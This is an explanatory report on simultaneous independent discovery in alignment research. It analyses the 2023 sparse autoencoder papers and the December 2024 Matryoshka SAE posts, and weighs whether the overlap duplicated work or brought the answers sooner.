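# Simultaneous independent discovery in alignment research: duplicated work or faster answers

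## What simultaneous discovery is and the two ways to read it

Simultaneous discovery, also called multiple discovery, happens when two or more people or teams independently reach the same result. The textbook cases are Newton and Leibniz with calculus and Darwin and Wallace with natural selection. It also happens in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend. In December, Nabeshima (2024) posted *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* on an online research forum. The post proposed a new way to train sparse autoencoders, small networks that researchers use to break a language model's internal activity into separate concepts. The following week, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) proposed the same method under the same name on the same forum, in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, and noted that they had worked "independently and in parallel".

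Bussmann had already commented under the first post that he had similar results on the way, and offered to collaborate or at least to "coordinate on not doing duplicate work". Nabeshima replied that "multiple independent validations of an approach" also seemed valuable. They had named a drawback and a benefit of the overlap, but neither mentioned the possibility that the method came out sooner because more than one team was pursuing it.

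The terms for such cases come from a 1961 paper by the sociologist Robert K. Merton, *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*. He called a discovery a multiple if scientists working independently had made it more than once. Singletons were "discoveries made only once in the history of science", as quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*. Merton thought that all discoveries are in principle multiples, so it was singletons that needed explaining. John Hedley Brooke, writing in the *London Review of Books*, illustrates the idea with Darwin, saying that if he had not reached his theory first, someone else would have. Part of Merton's evidence was how much scientists worry about priority, which is suggestive but shows only that they believe they have rivals close behind.

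Merton's hypothesis also doesn't specify when someone else would have made the same discovery, so a week later or thirty years later would both satisfy it. His definition sets no time limit either, because it covers discoveries that Henry Cavendish never made known in his lifetime and that others made again. In this report, the gap is the time between the first team's publication of a result and the next team's.

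Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that a discovery becomes nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned to the problem. These conditions are separate. A common trigger is an earlier paper, tool or benchmark that puts a result within reach of several teams at once, while crowding is when many teams work on the same question at the same time.

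Whitty (2018), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, describes a mathematical trigger as an "unlocking idea". His example is the 2005 breakthrough by Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım on the gaps between prime numbers, which opened the way for independent advances by Zhang and Maynard in 2013. The eight-year gap shows that a trigger alone does not determine when a result will arrive. A trigger also need not lead to simultaneous discovery. Whitty suggests that very technical methods make it less likely, because few people can use them and those few tend to coordinate. He cites a 1977 conjecture in graph theory, proved in 1998 by a doctoral student whose supervisor was a leading expert in the one technique that worked. He judged a second proof that year very unlikely.

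### Why a short gap fits both readings

A multiple can be read as the second team spending months on a result that was about to exist anyway, or as several teams competing and so producing the first result sooner. The short gap between the two results doesn't prove the first reading, as working through an example shows, but it looks like proof, and people who hold that view tend to cite it.

Suppose two teams start on the same day, have no contact, and publish in weeks 26 and 27. Suppose also that the work was routine, so any competent team would have needed about half a year. With only one of these teams, the result would have appeared in week 26 or 27, depending on which team it was. Having both teams therefore took about half a year of extra work and produced the result at most one week sooner.

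Now keep the dates and make the work risky. Each project has an even chance of hitting a snag that costs another 26 weeks, and one team's luck has no bearing on the other's. A single team would then publish in week 39 on average, halfway between 26 and 52. With two teams, the first result slips to week 52 only if both hit a snag, which happens one time in four, so the average is

$$0.75 \times 26 + 0.25 \times 52 = 32.5 \text{ weeks.}$$

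The second team brings the answer forward by six and a half weeks on average. But when both projects run smoothly, which happens one time in four, an outsider sees two papers about a week apart, as in the routine case.

The second team still changed nothing in the smooth run, as someone who favours the first reading can point out, but a funder has to decide whether to back a second team before knowing how the run will go. This argument depends on the teams hitting separate snags. If both are waiting for the same tool, a second team doesn't protect against the delay.

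Rivalry makes the gap between publications an even less reliable guide to the speed-up. A team that fears a competitor may compress a 40-week plan into 26 weeks. Without the competitor, its result would have come 14 weeks later, even though the two teams published only a week apart. Rivalry can also shorten the gap itself. A team that has just been beaten to publication may put out whatever it has within days. The gap then reflects how fast the second team could write up its work, which may have been months from what the team would have considered finished.

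Which reading is right depends on the counterfactual delay, which is how much later the result would have appeared if some of the teams had not worked on it. The time between the teams' results equals this delay only in the simplest case, where the schedules were fixed, neither team reacted to the other, and the question is only about that one discovery.

Some of the disagreement is about labour and evidence rather than timing. Whether the second team duplicated work depends on how much of it the first team had already done, and whether the answer came earlier depends on the counterfactual delay. Whether the answer is more trustworthy is a separate question about evidence. The week-27 team in the routine example repeated nearly everything and sped up nothing, but if it wrote its own code and used a different language model, readers have better grounds for believing the result. Conversely,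 a rival that frightens the first team into hurrying, then drops the project once scooped, makes the answer arrive sooner but adds no evidence and never appears in the literature.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda treated their overlap with Nabeshima as evidence for their result when they called it "a natural replication in both directions". The overlap does offer some support, because their team didn't know in advance what it was supposed to find, as a team replicating a published result would. But the support is weaker than it looks if both teams relied on the same flawed measurement, or if other teams tried the idea, failed and published nothing.

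### When results are the same and teams independent

Historians have found that apparent simultaneous discoveries often turn out to be discoveries of different things. Whitty quotes Thomas Kuhn on the conservation of energy, a standard example. Kuhn thought the supposed co-discoverers had found different pieces of the theory, and he described the "rapid and often disorderly emergence" of these pieces, which others soon assembled. Alignment papers could be misread in a similar way, since two teams can use the same terms and publish in the same month but have found different things.

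Six checks cover most of what can go wrong, three for sameness and three for independence.

1. Did the teams ask the same question? The wording may differ. Kuratowski was studying curves in topology and Frink and Smith were studying graphs when they found the same theorem about which graphs can lie flat in a plane. The test is whether an answer to one team's question would have answered the other's.
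2. Did they use the same method? The new step has to match, while the surrounding details may vary. In a later forum comment Bussmann reported that he had set a group of AI agents on the same sparse autoencoder task as another researcher two weeks earlier, and that his agents had found a different solution. That is crowding, but the two solutions are not one discovery.
3. Did they reach the same finding, at the same strength? Ford and Fulkerson reported a central theorem about flows through networks in 1954, and Kotzig's independent version of 1956 was a restricted one.
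4. Were the author lists separate?
5. Did each team have its result before it saw the other's drafts, code or early numbers?
6. Did the teams have separate advisers? Wedderburn and Dickson, who both proved what is now Wedderburn's Little Theorem, were at the same institution at the critical time and in close contact, so an idea could have passed between them without either noticing.

Two teams that read the same published paper and each took the next step alone still count as independent. The second check should apply somewhat loosely to criticisms of a method, because two teams may use quite different experiments to reach the same published finding about whether the method does what its proponents claimed. Those teams duplicated less work, and their agreement is stronger evidence.

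Nobody can apply such checks by hand to a whole literature. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, used a rougher criterion to search more than 40 million journal articles. They counted papers as multiples if they independently displaced the same earlier reference in later citations, which they take to suggest that the papers are functionally equivalent. The criterion suits a study of that size, but two papers could displace the same reference with different methods. For a single pair, it also helps to look at how later authors give credit. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, cite both Matryoshka posts together for one method, which suggests that at least some specialists regard them as the same.

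### What a publication date means in alignment research

Alignment researchers usually release a paper first as a preprint, before peer review, on the server arXiv. Conference publication comes months later. A good deal of work appears even earlier, or only, as posts on the Alignment Forum and its parent site LessWrong, where readers comment and authors reply.

One result can therefore have several dates. The Matryoshka posts are from December 2024. The two sides then joined forces, and *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) came out as a preprint in March. Bussmann and colleagues presented it at ICML, a large machine learning conference, on 15 July 2025. Anyone counting multiples from the conference programme would find one paper and record a singleton. The right date for measuring a gap is the first public appearance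 in any form.

That date is imperfect because a forum post can come out at almost any stage of a project. One team may post after a toy experiment and another only after a full set of benchmarks, so the gap between their posts partly reflects a difference in habits. The comments help correct for this, and few other sciences have anything as convenient. When Bussmann commented under Nabeshima's post that he could confirm the improvement on Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model, he left a public record that he had results before publishing his own post.

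Mentorship programmes also affect when papers appear. The best known, MATS, places newcomers with established alignment researchers for a few months. Bussmann and Leask did their Matryoshka work in the extension phase of its sixth round, with Neel Nanda as mentor. Participants in a round start together and face similar deadlines, so their papers are likely to appear close together whether or not anyone is racing. A mentor who supervises several projects can also carry an idea from one to another, which the sixth check is meant to detect. MATS also lists its alumni's papers publicly, with dates and citation counts, which gives participants a reason to care about being first.

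### Activations, probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

Judging whether two teams found the same thing takes some technical background. A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, which pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for every token, called activations. Nabeshima used a small model trained on simple children's stories, in which each list has 768 numbers and can be treated as a point in a 768-dimensional space. Much of the research assumes that a concept such as "this is a female name" corresponds to a direction in such a space, and that the concept is more strongly present the further a point lies along that direction.

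A linear probe uses labelled examples to look for such a direction. The researcher collects activations $\mathbf{x}$ from texts that do and do not have some property, then fits a direction $\mathbf{w}$ and a constant $b$ so that $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b$ is positive when the property is present and negative when it is absent. Probes take little compute to train and are often accurate. But a probe can find only properties that somebody thought to label, and its success shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

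Steering comes closer to testing whether the model uses a direction. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is running and checks whether the output changes as expected. This does not change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Fine-tuning changes the weights by continuing the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The new behaviour persists afterwards and can spread to situations the examples did not cover.

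A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, looks for directions without labels. It has two parts. With $E$ and $D$ for two matrices of learned weights, and $c$ and $d$ for two lists of learned constants, the definition that Bussmann and colleagues give comes to

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(E\,\mathbf{x} + c), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = D\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + d.$$

The first formula is the encoder. It turns an activation $\mathbf{x}$ into a much longer list $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$, whose entries are called latents, and the function $\sigma$ keeps them from going negative and sets many of them to zero. The second formula is the decoder, which has one direction for each latent. It adds up the directions of the active latents, each in proportion to its strength, to produce an approximate copy $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ of the original. The full set of directions is the dictionary. In the classic version,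 training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which is large when the copy is poor. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the latents' strengths multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. The penalty pushes the network to use only a few latents at a time. Without it, the network could copy the activation by switching on thousands, and no single latent would need to mean anything. Nabeshima's larger SAEs had about 25,000 latents for those 768 numbers, and in one setting an average of only 30 were active per token. Researchers hope that each latent then stands for a concept a person can recognise.

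*Feature Hedging* (2025) lists several choices of $\sigma$, including TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ strongest latents. Two papers that use different choices of $\sigma$ can still report the same discovery if the new idea in both is not the choice of $\sigma$.

The variants share a weakness. Researchers want a dictionary that helps them understand the model, but, as Bussmann, Leask and Nanda concede, they cannot measure that directly, so they train for sparsity as a proxy. Two teams that train and score their dictionaries on the same proxy can agree closely and both be wrong about whether the dictionaries are useful.

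## Sparse autoencoders for language models, published twice in autumn 2023

Two teams reported, less than five weeks apart, that sparse autoencoders can pick out recognisable concepts inside a language model. In September, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) tried the method on small open models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. On 4 October, the AI company Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023). Both teams took up a method that Sharkey, Braun and Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture had presented in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a forum post of 13 December 2022 that they called an interim research report.

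The problem behind all three is superposition. Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues mention one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. *Toy Models of Superposition*, an earlier Anthropic paper (2022), proposed that a network can store more concepts than it has neurons if each concept gets its own direction and the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder might recover those directions, but researchers can't check this on a real model because they don't know the true directions.

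Sharkey, Braun and Millidge therefore made artificial activations from directions they had chosen. The autoencoder recovered these directions almost completely, even when the dictionary was several times larger than necessary. On a six-layer language model, their indicators looked so different from those for the artificial data that they couldn't tell whether the method had worked. They posted the unfinished work anyway so that others could build on it in parallel.

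The next steps were also public. In April 2023 the same three researchers posted slides, *Minor sparse coding update*, with somewhat more encouraging results, mostly from January and February. Members of Cunningham's team published replications in June. A forum post on 5 July described more than 600 single-concept latents in a small language model, and another on 17 July compared sparse autoencoders with rival methods using an automated score.

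The gap depends on which date is used for the first team. If the finding first appeared on 17 July, Anthropic's paper followed eleven weeks later. Using conference dates would reverse the order, because the peer-reviewed version of the September preprint (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) came out the year after Anthropic's paper.

### What each team did

Three days after Anthropic's paper, a member of Cunningham's team posted *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023). The main differences, with figures from the two papers, are these:

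| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Pythia-410M (24 layers) | Their own one-layer model |
| Activations | Mainly the residual stream, 512 or 1,024 numbers per token | The MLP layer, 512 neurons |
| Encoder and decoder | Tied | Untied |
| Activation vectors used in training | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
| Latents that stop responding | Left alone | Reset during training |
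| Cost of using the copy | Perplexity rises from 25 to 40 (Pythia-70M, layer 2) | 21% of the layer's benefit lost |

The residual stream is the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. The MLP is a block of neurons within a layer that works on each token separately. Both teams used language models trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text.

The last row does not show which autoencoder was better, because its two results use different measures and involve different parts of the model. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a poor copy of the residual stream damages everything the model has computed so far. Anthropic's figure compares the damage from a poor copy of one MLP layer with the damage from deleting that layer. The copy kept 79% of the layer's benefit with 4,096 latents and 94.5% in an extreme setting with 131,072.

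Tying means the encoder reuses the decoder's weights, so in the earlier notation $E = D^{\top}$. Cunningham and colleagues tied theirs because they expected the direction that detects a concept to be the one that represents it. Tying also halves the memory needed and makes clear which direction belongs to each latent. Bricken and colleagues found that with untied weights, the encoder directions of similar latents tilted away from each other, which kept one latent from activating the others. In a comment published with their paper, Neel Nanda reported a replication on another one-layer model, where each latent's encoder and decoder directions had a median cosine similarity of only 0.5, which he took as evidence against tying. Cunningham's team had noticed that tying did no harm on the residual stream but lost them latents on MLP data, so the teams probably disagreed partly because they studied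 different parts of the model.

To test whether the latents were interpretable, Cunningham and colleagues relied mainly on an automated score that OpenAI researchers had introduced earlier that year. GPT-4 describes a latent based on passages that strongly activate it, and GPT-3.5 uses the description to predict the latent's activation on other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The latents scored higher than the individual dimensions of the residual stream, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions. But the first five latents in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57, and the advantage over the best alternative had disappeared by layer 4 of Pythia-70M.

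The team also checked whether the model used the latents. Given "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a model should continue with "Bob". They ran a version of the sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", then copied latent values from that run into the original run. They needed to copy fewer latents than principal components, one of the statistical alternatives, to shift the output by the same amount.

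Bricken and colleagues trusted human judgement most. One of them, Adam Jermyn, rated latents and neurons on a scale up to 14 without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A 0 meant he couldn't guess what the neuron stood for. He had time to rate only 162 latents and neurons, but automated scoring with Anthropic's model, Claude, was consistent with his ratings. The team also tested how latents affected the output. When they forced a latent for Arabic script to its maximum, the model began producing Arabic. A second model trained from a different random start had similar latents. The median correlation between each latent and its closest match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

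Anthropic had the better evidence that individual latents were interpretable, but it came from a model with about 200,000 non-embedding parameters, by the comparison post's estimate. Pythia-410M has about 300 million. Bricken and colleagues cited other researchers' results on multilayer models as a reason to think their own would generalise. The overlap produced evidence that a larger budget for either project might not have, because each team tested a case the other had left open.

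Researchers later disputed the method's value. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports broadly similar quality scores for trained transformers and for ones with random weights.

### How far the teams were independent

Both teams took the idea of using sparse autoencoders from the interim report, so the method itself was not a simultaneous discovery. Working separately, they then published findings that it could undo superposition in a language model, as its proponents had hoped.

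The two papers match less closely in their details. Cunningham and colleagues also tried the MLP, with mixed success, because many latents stopped responding to any input. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score. Bricken and colleagues addressed this by periodically resetting inactive latents and directing them toward the inputs the autoencoder reconstructed worst. The September paper offered no reliable method for the MLP, so Anthropic's work on that problem wasn't a repeat.

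The two papers share no authors. Sharkey supervised Cunningham's project, while Chris Olah gave research guidance at Anthropic. It is harder to establish whether each team had its result before it saw the other's. The comparison post's author believed both teams were "pleasantly surprised" to find each other working along similar lines. He also thought both had followed the interim report's lead, though he didn't know how directly it had inspired Anthropic.

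The acknowledgements show some of the contact between the teams. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge thanked Trenton Bricken, later the first author of Anthropic's paper, for comments on the interim report, so he knew of the method by December 2022. By early June 2023 he had replicated the result on artificial data, and members of Cunningham's team knew that he had. Cunningham and colleagues thanked Jermyn for feedback on earlier versions of their paper. Bricken and colleagues thanked Cunningham and coauthors Ewart, Huben and Logan Smith for detailed comments on theirs, and cited the first team's forum posts from the summer. Both teams also thanked three OpenAI researchers who had helped create the automated score.

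None of these acknowledgements is dated. The comments may have been ordinary courtesy between colleagues, sent after each team had its main results. But one team may also have learned from them early on that the approach was working, which would have helped it decide whether to continue. The two teams wrote their own code and collected their own data, so the pair counts as a multiple on a generous reading of the fifth check, though this is unproven on a strict reading.

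A flaw in the automated score could have inflated the results for both sets of latents. Jermyn's blind ratings and the tests on model output make it unlikely that such a flaw explains the whole result, but most of this evidence comes from Anthropic.

### What had kept other teams from publishing sooner

Most of the techniques behind the two papers were old. Dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, goes back at least to Olshausen and Field's work on the visual cortex in the 1990s. Bricken and colleagues list several later applications to word embeddings, the numerical representations of words that preceded today's language models, and one of these used a sparse autoencoder. In 2021 Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to the residual stream of a 12-layer transformer. The technique was available well before 2023, so something else must explain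 why the two papers didn't appear sooner.

One thing earlier work lacked was a reason to look for more directions than a layer has dimensions. According to Bricken and colleagues, Yun's team looked for fewer directions than dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* gave a reason to look for more in September 2022 and named dictionary learning as one of three ways forward. The interim report followed three months later.

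Sharkey, Braun and Millidge hadn't expected anything as simple as a plain autoencoder to recover the true directions, and neither had a couple of others working on the problem. A textbook already contained a proof that the same kind of penalty could do it, but apparently this hadn't convinced people studying neural networks. The experiment on artificial data required few resources, and its main effect may have been to persuade people to try the method.

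About nine months passed between the interim report and the September paper. Computing power doesn't explain the gap, at least for the first team, because a typical training run on the small Pythia models took Cunningham and colleagues under an hour on one graphics card. The interim report had warned that extracting concepts from the largest models might cost more than training them. It also gave a very tentative estimate that a model with 256 numbers per token held over 100,000 concepts. Sharkey later regretted giving that figure because he thought many people had read too much into it.

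Smaller obstacles seem to have mattered more. Conjecture's code was proprietary, so others had to write their own until the June replication made a version public. Sharkey later strongly suspected that his team hadn't trained its language-model autoencoders for long enough. He had also scaled the sparsity penalty in a way that made good settings harder to find, a mistake he recalled Smith catching during the later project. Except on artificial data, there was no convenient way to tell whether a dictionary was good until OpenAI's automated score appeared, about two months before the first team used it in its July post.

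Anthropic was delayed for a different reason. Bricken and colleagues had spent a significant amount of time trying to build models without superposition, and stopped only when they found that even neurons that fired one at a time could represent mixtures of concepts. They credit Sharkey's team with focusing on sparse autoencoders while the Anthropic team still considered them one option among several.

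This history gives some support to the view that having a second team produced the answer sooner. In the worked example with risky projects, the benefit came from teams running into different problems, and many of the problems here were different. Cunningham's team could have stayed stuck on inactive latents, or Anthropic could have spent longer on sparse architectures, without holding up the other team. But both teams started from the artificial-data experiment, so having two of them gave no protection against that experiment never being done.

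### Whether any one team was critical

A reader commented on the comparison post that the two papers showed that the field was in a period of multiple discovery. The reader took this to mean that many teams were racing to get the easiest results, that "no one team is critical", and that slowing research would require stopping all of them.

The comment is plausible for the main finding, that sparse autoencoders worked. If Cunningham's team had dropped the project in the spring, Anthropic would probably still have reported it, and the reverse also seems likely. The comment is less plausible for the teams' other findings. Without Anthropic there would have been no convincing MLP result that autumn, and without Cunningham's team there would have been less reason to expect the method to work beyond one layer.

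This pair can't show how common duplication is in alignment research, because readers noticed it for being a pair. The episode would look the same whether 5 or 60 in 100 alignment results had a second team close behind. Estimating the share would require listing results without regard to whether anyone duplicated them, then looking for rivals. There is also little sign of a race in this case, since members of each team were commenting on the other's drafts.

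The comment also leaves out Sharkey, Braun and Millidge. No other team is known to have had the same result in December 2022, and both later teams used what they posted. Sharkey has estimated that the post sped up the field by between 0.1 and 4 months. At the low end, his team wasn't critical either, but at the high end, its absence would have delayed the field by more than the eleven weeks between the first team's July post and Anthropic's paper.

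## Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, December 2024

The two posts on Matryoshka sparse autoencoders are more alike than the two 2023 papers, and there is less doubt that their authors worked separately. A comment dated 26 December 2024 links to the second post, by Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, so both were public by then.

### Feature absorption

Training rewards a sparse autoencoder for keeping few latents active at a time, which can distort what the latents represent. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* illustrates this with a dictionary that has one latent for words starting with E and another for the word "elephant". Both should be active on "elephant", but the first is redundant because "elephant" always starts with E. The autoencoder can add the "starts with E" direction to the elephant latent and leave the general latent off, which reconstructs the activation just as accurately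 with one active latent instead of two. The general latent then represents words that start with E, except "elephant".

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues described this fault in *A is for Absorption* in September 2024 and named it feature absorption. One of them later explained in a forum comment that they had looked for 26 latents, one per letter, that Gemma-2-2B relied on for spelling, and couldn't find a set that worked. A researcher who uses the general latent to detect a concept can easily miss the exceptions, because the latent behaves as expected on most words.

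Nabeshima found an example in the small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one was active on female words such as "she", "girl" and girls' names. In a dictionary of 1,000, the closest latent was often inactive on "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own latents. In an ordinary dictionary of 25,000, the closest match was active only on forms of "she". The larger dictionaries gained detail but lost the general concept. Training several dictionaries of different sizes would keep both, but anyone tracing a computation through the model would have to choose a size at every step.

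### The shared solution and its two versions

Both posts propose training several dictionaries at once, one inside the other like Russian dolls. The smallest contains only the first latents in the list, the next contains those and some more, and the largest contains them all. Each has to reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it. In the notation used earlier, and leaving out a standard auxiliary term, the loss in the later joint paper by Bussmann and colleagues comes to

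$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \left\| \mathbf{x} - \left( D_{1:m}\,\mathbf{f}_{1:m}(\mathbf{x}) + d \right) \right\|_2^2.$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of dictionary sizes, $\mathbf{f}_{1:m}(\mathbf{x})$ is the list of the first $m$ latents, and $D_{1:m}$ contains their directions. If $\mathcal{M}$ contains only the full dictionary size, the sum reduces to the ordinary reconstruction loss.

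Suppose "starts with E" is latent 50 and "elephant" is latent 20,000. A dictionary made of the first 2,304 latents has no elephant latent. If latent 50 is off on "elephant", that dictionary's reconstruction lacks the "starts with E" direction and its error rises, so latent 50 must stay on to keep the total loss low. This works only if the general latent comes before the specific one and at least one dictionary ends between them.

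The two versions choose dictionary sizes differently. For each training batch, Nabeshima used the full dictionary and nine other sizes drawn at random from a distribution that favours small ones. Bussmann's team used five fixed sizes: 2,304, 4,608, 9,216, 18,432 and 36,864. With fixed sizes, two latents in the same group always appear in the same dictionaries, so one could still absorb the other. Random sizes can separate any two latents, though they rarely separate neighbours.

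| | Nabeshima | Bussmann, Leask and Nanda |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary sizes | Ten per batch, nine of them random | Five, fixed |
| Latents in the full dictionary | About 25,000 | 36,864 |
| What keeps latents sparse | A logarithmic penalty | BatchTopK |
| Order of the latents | Re-sorted every batch by contribution | Left to training |
| Test cases | A toy model and a 4-layer TinyStories model | Gemma-2-2B |
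| Tokens used to train the autoencoders | 100 million | 500 million |

BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that keeps the $B \times K$ strongest latents across a batch of $B$ tokens, so a token may have more or fewer than $K$ active latents. Nabeshima later rechecked the evidence for the re-sorting and was no longer confident that it helped.

By the first three of the six checks, this is one discovery. The question and the new step were the same, and the choices in the table are surrounding details. The finding was also the same, but the evidence for it differed a good deal.

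Nabeshima's toy model used artificial concepts arranged in a tree, in which a specific concept never appears without its general one. Nabeshima had chosen the concepts and so knew the right answer. In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the general latents were inactive whenever a specific one was active. The Matryoshka version recovered the true pattern on most runs. On the stories model, the large Matryoshka dictionary contained a latent whose activity correlated at 0.98 with that of the original latent for female words. Nabeshima saw some apparent absorption in the Matryoshka dictionaries, but it seemed rarer than in ordinary ones.

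The first post gave no absorption rate and didn't test a language model of realistic size. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* tested one and reported absorption rates, using the first-letter test from Chanin and colleagues. That test trains a linear probe to recognise a word's first letter, then counts how often the probe is right while a single latent tied to the particular word is active in place of the general ones. The rate stayed around 0.03 for the Matryoshka dictionaries at every size, and reached about 0.29 for the larger ordinary ones.

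Bussmann's team also ran probing tests, which Nabeshima's post lacked, with mixed results. In one, they trained a simple classifier on the few latents that best predicted some property of a text. The Matryoshka dictionaries did no better than ordinary ones, and their scores didn't rise steadily with size, even though each larger dictionary contains the smaller ones. The team suspected that the test was selecting the wrong latents, but said it didn't know how to interpret the results. The Matryoshka dictionaries did better on a different test, which removes one concept and checks that the others survive. Both kinds scored about the same on automated interpretability, with every dictionary between 0.84 and 0.88.

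Both posts report that the method makes reconstructions of activations less accurate. Nabeshima's Matryoshka dictionaries often reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary dictionaries 0.4 times their size. On Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann's team found that the less accurate reconstructions hardly affected the model's predictions, at least for the largest dictionaries.

### Where the idea came from

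The nesting comes from Matryoshka representation learning, which Kusupati and colleagues introduced in 2022 to train models to represent data as lists of numbers that remain useful when only the first part of each list is kept. Both posts cite this work, which explains why two teams without contact chose the same unusual name. Nabeshima also credits a 2014 paper by Rippel, Gelbart and Adams on a related technique. As with sparse autoencoders in 2023, the technique had existed for years before language model researchers had a strong reason to use it this way.

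The absorption paper motivated both posts, which appeared about three months later. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a follow-up by the same authors, reproduces the fault on artificial data, and Nabeshima's toy model is similar to theirs. Bussmann's team had worked on a closely related problem even earlier. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* (Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues, 24 August 2024) described training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the first. The second autoencoder could split a latent for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

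SAEBench, a shared benchmark, was also a trigger, but probably for only one team. It combines the first-letter test with several others, and it let Bussmann's team measure absorption quickly. Adam Karvonen, the benchmark's lead author, helped run it. Nabeshima's post doesn't use SAEBench.

Bussmann's team also thanked Tom White "for first planting the seed" of applying Matryoshka representations to sparse autoencoders. Nabeshima's acknowledgements don't mention White. If Nabeshima and White never spoke, at least two people thought of the combination separately before either post existed. That would make it more likely that someone would have published the method within months even without one of the teams.

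But the triggers didn't make nested dictionaries inevitable, since some people working on the same fault were pursuing other solutions. Under the forum post about the absorption paper, a researcher who had co-written the August post suggested training the autoencoder against a second one that tries to take its latents apart. A researcher who had worked on the absorption paper thought this was the wrong direction. That group had instead proposed tying the encoder to the decoder, which seemed to cure absorption on artificial data. By 30 December it had reported in *Broken Latents* that these tied autoencoders still appeared to suffer from absorption on Gemma-2-2B.

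The evidence of independence is better than for the 2023 pair. The two posts share no authors, no funder and no names in their acknowledgements. Nabeshima cited the August post, but it was already public. Under Nabeshima's post, Bussmann mentioned Gemma-2-2B results from SAEBench, which he could hardly have had so soon unless his project was well advanced.

### Comments, then a joint paper

Nabeshima replied to Bussmann's offer to collaborate by saying that Bussmann's work probably had better benchmarks, a TopK version and larger models, which the first post lacked. Nabeshima then proposed a call and promised to send a private message.

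Bussmann and Nabeshima are joint first authors of the joint paper, with their order decided by a coin flip. Karvonen and Nanda are the other authors, and Leask appears in the acknowledgements. Bussmann and colleagues kept Nabeshima's toy model and stories model and added larger experiments on Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents. With an average of 40 latents active per token, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka dictionary and 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary. The Matryoshka dictionaries explained 70% of the variation in the activations, compared with 72% for the ordinary ones.

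The probing results also improved. Across 35 tasks, the Matryoshka dictionaries now beat ordinary BatchTopK ones at every level of sparsity. It's hard to credit the merger for this, because the new experiments used a different layer and a larger dictionary, and Karvonen had already been helping Bussmann's team with the benchmark in December.

The merger allowed a direct comparison of the two versions. On dictionaries of about 16,000 latents, random and fixed sizes performed similarly, though random sizes did slightly worse on two of the tests. The joint paper therefore used fixed sizes for Gemma-2-2B. Later users can conclude that the choice hardly matters, which neither December post could have shown alone.

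A reader, meanwhile, had found a weakness in an assumption behind both versions, that a small dictionary trained alone will learn clean general concepts. In the comment of 26 December, the reader tested this with one general concept and two specific ones. When the general concept was present, it appeared with the first specific concept 40% of the time, with the second 40% of the time, and alone otherwise. A dictionary with a single latent learned a blend of all three directions instead of the general one.

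Mixing some of each specific concept into a general latent lowers the squared error. If the three directions are perpendicular and of length one, and we ignore the sparsity penalty and the constant $d$, a latent that points exactly along the general direction leaves an average squared error of 0.80 on inputs where the concept is present. The best single direction adds about 0.43 of each specific concept and cuts the error to 0.46. The same mixing reduces the error of the smallest dictionary in a Matryoshka autoencoder, so its general latents will tend to carry traces of the specific ones.

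The reader expected the version by Bussmann's team to have this problem too, but hadn't tested it. Nobody knows how often concepts occur together in real language models, so it is unclear how much the problem matters there. The agreement between the two posts was no evidence against the problem, because both had made the same assumption.

### What a month's earlier contact would have saved

If Nabeshima and Bussmann had learned of each other's projects in mid-November, they might have been able to answer some of each other's questions. Each post ends with a list of open questions, and the other side had already worked on several of them. Nabeshima asked whether the method could be extended to TopK and whether it would work on more realistic language models with more training data, and Bussmann's team had results on both. Bussmann's team asked whether re-sorting the latents helped and whether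 the larger dictionaries should be allowed to influence how the smaller ones learn. In a comment under *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, Nabeshima answered from experience that leaving out the re-sorting made little difference and that blocking the influence had made the later latents much less interpretable.

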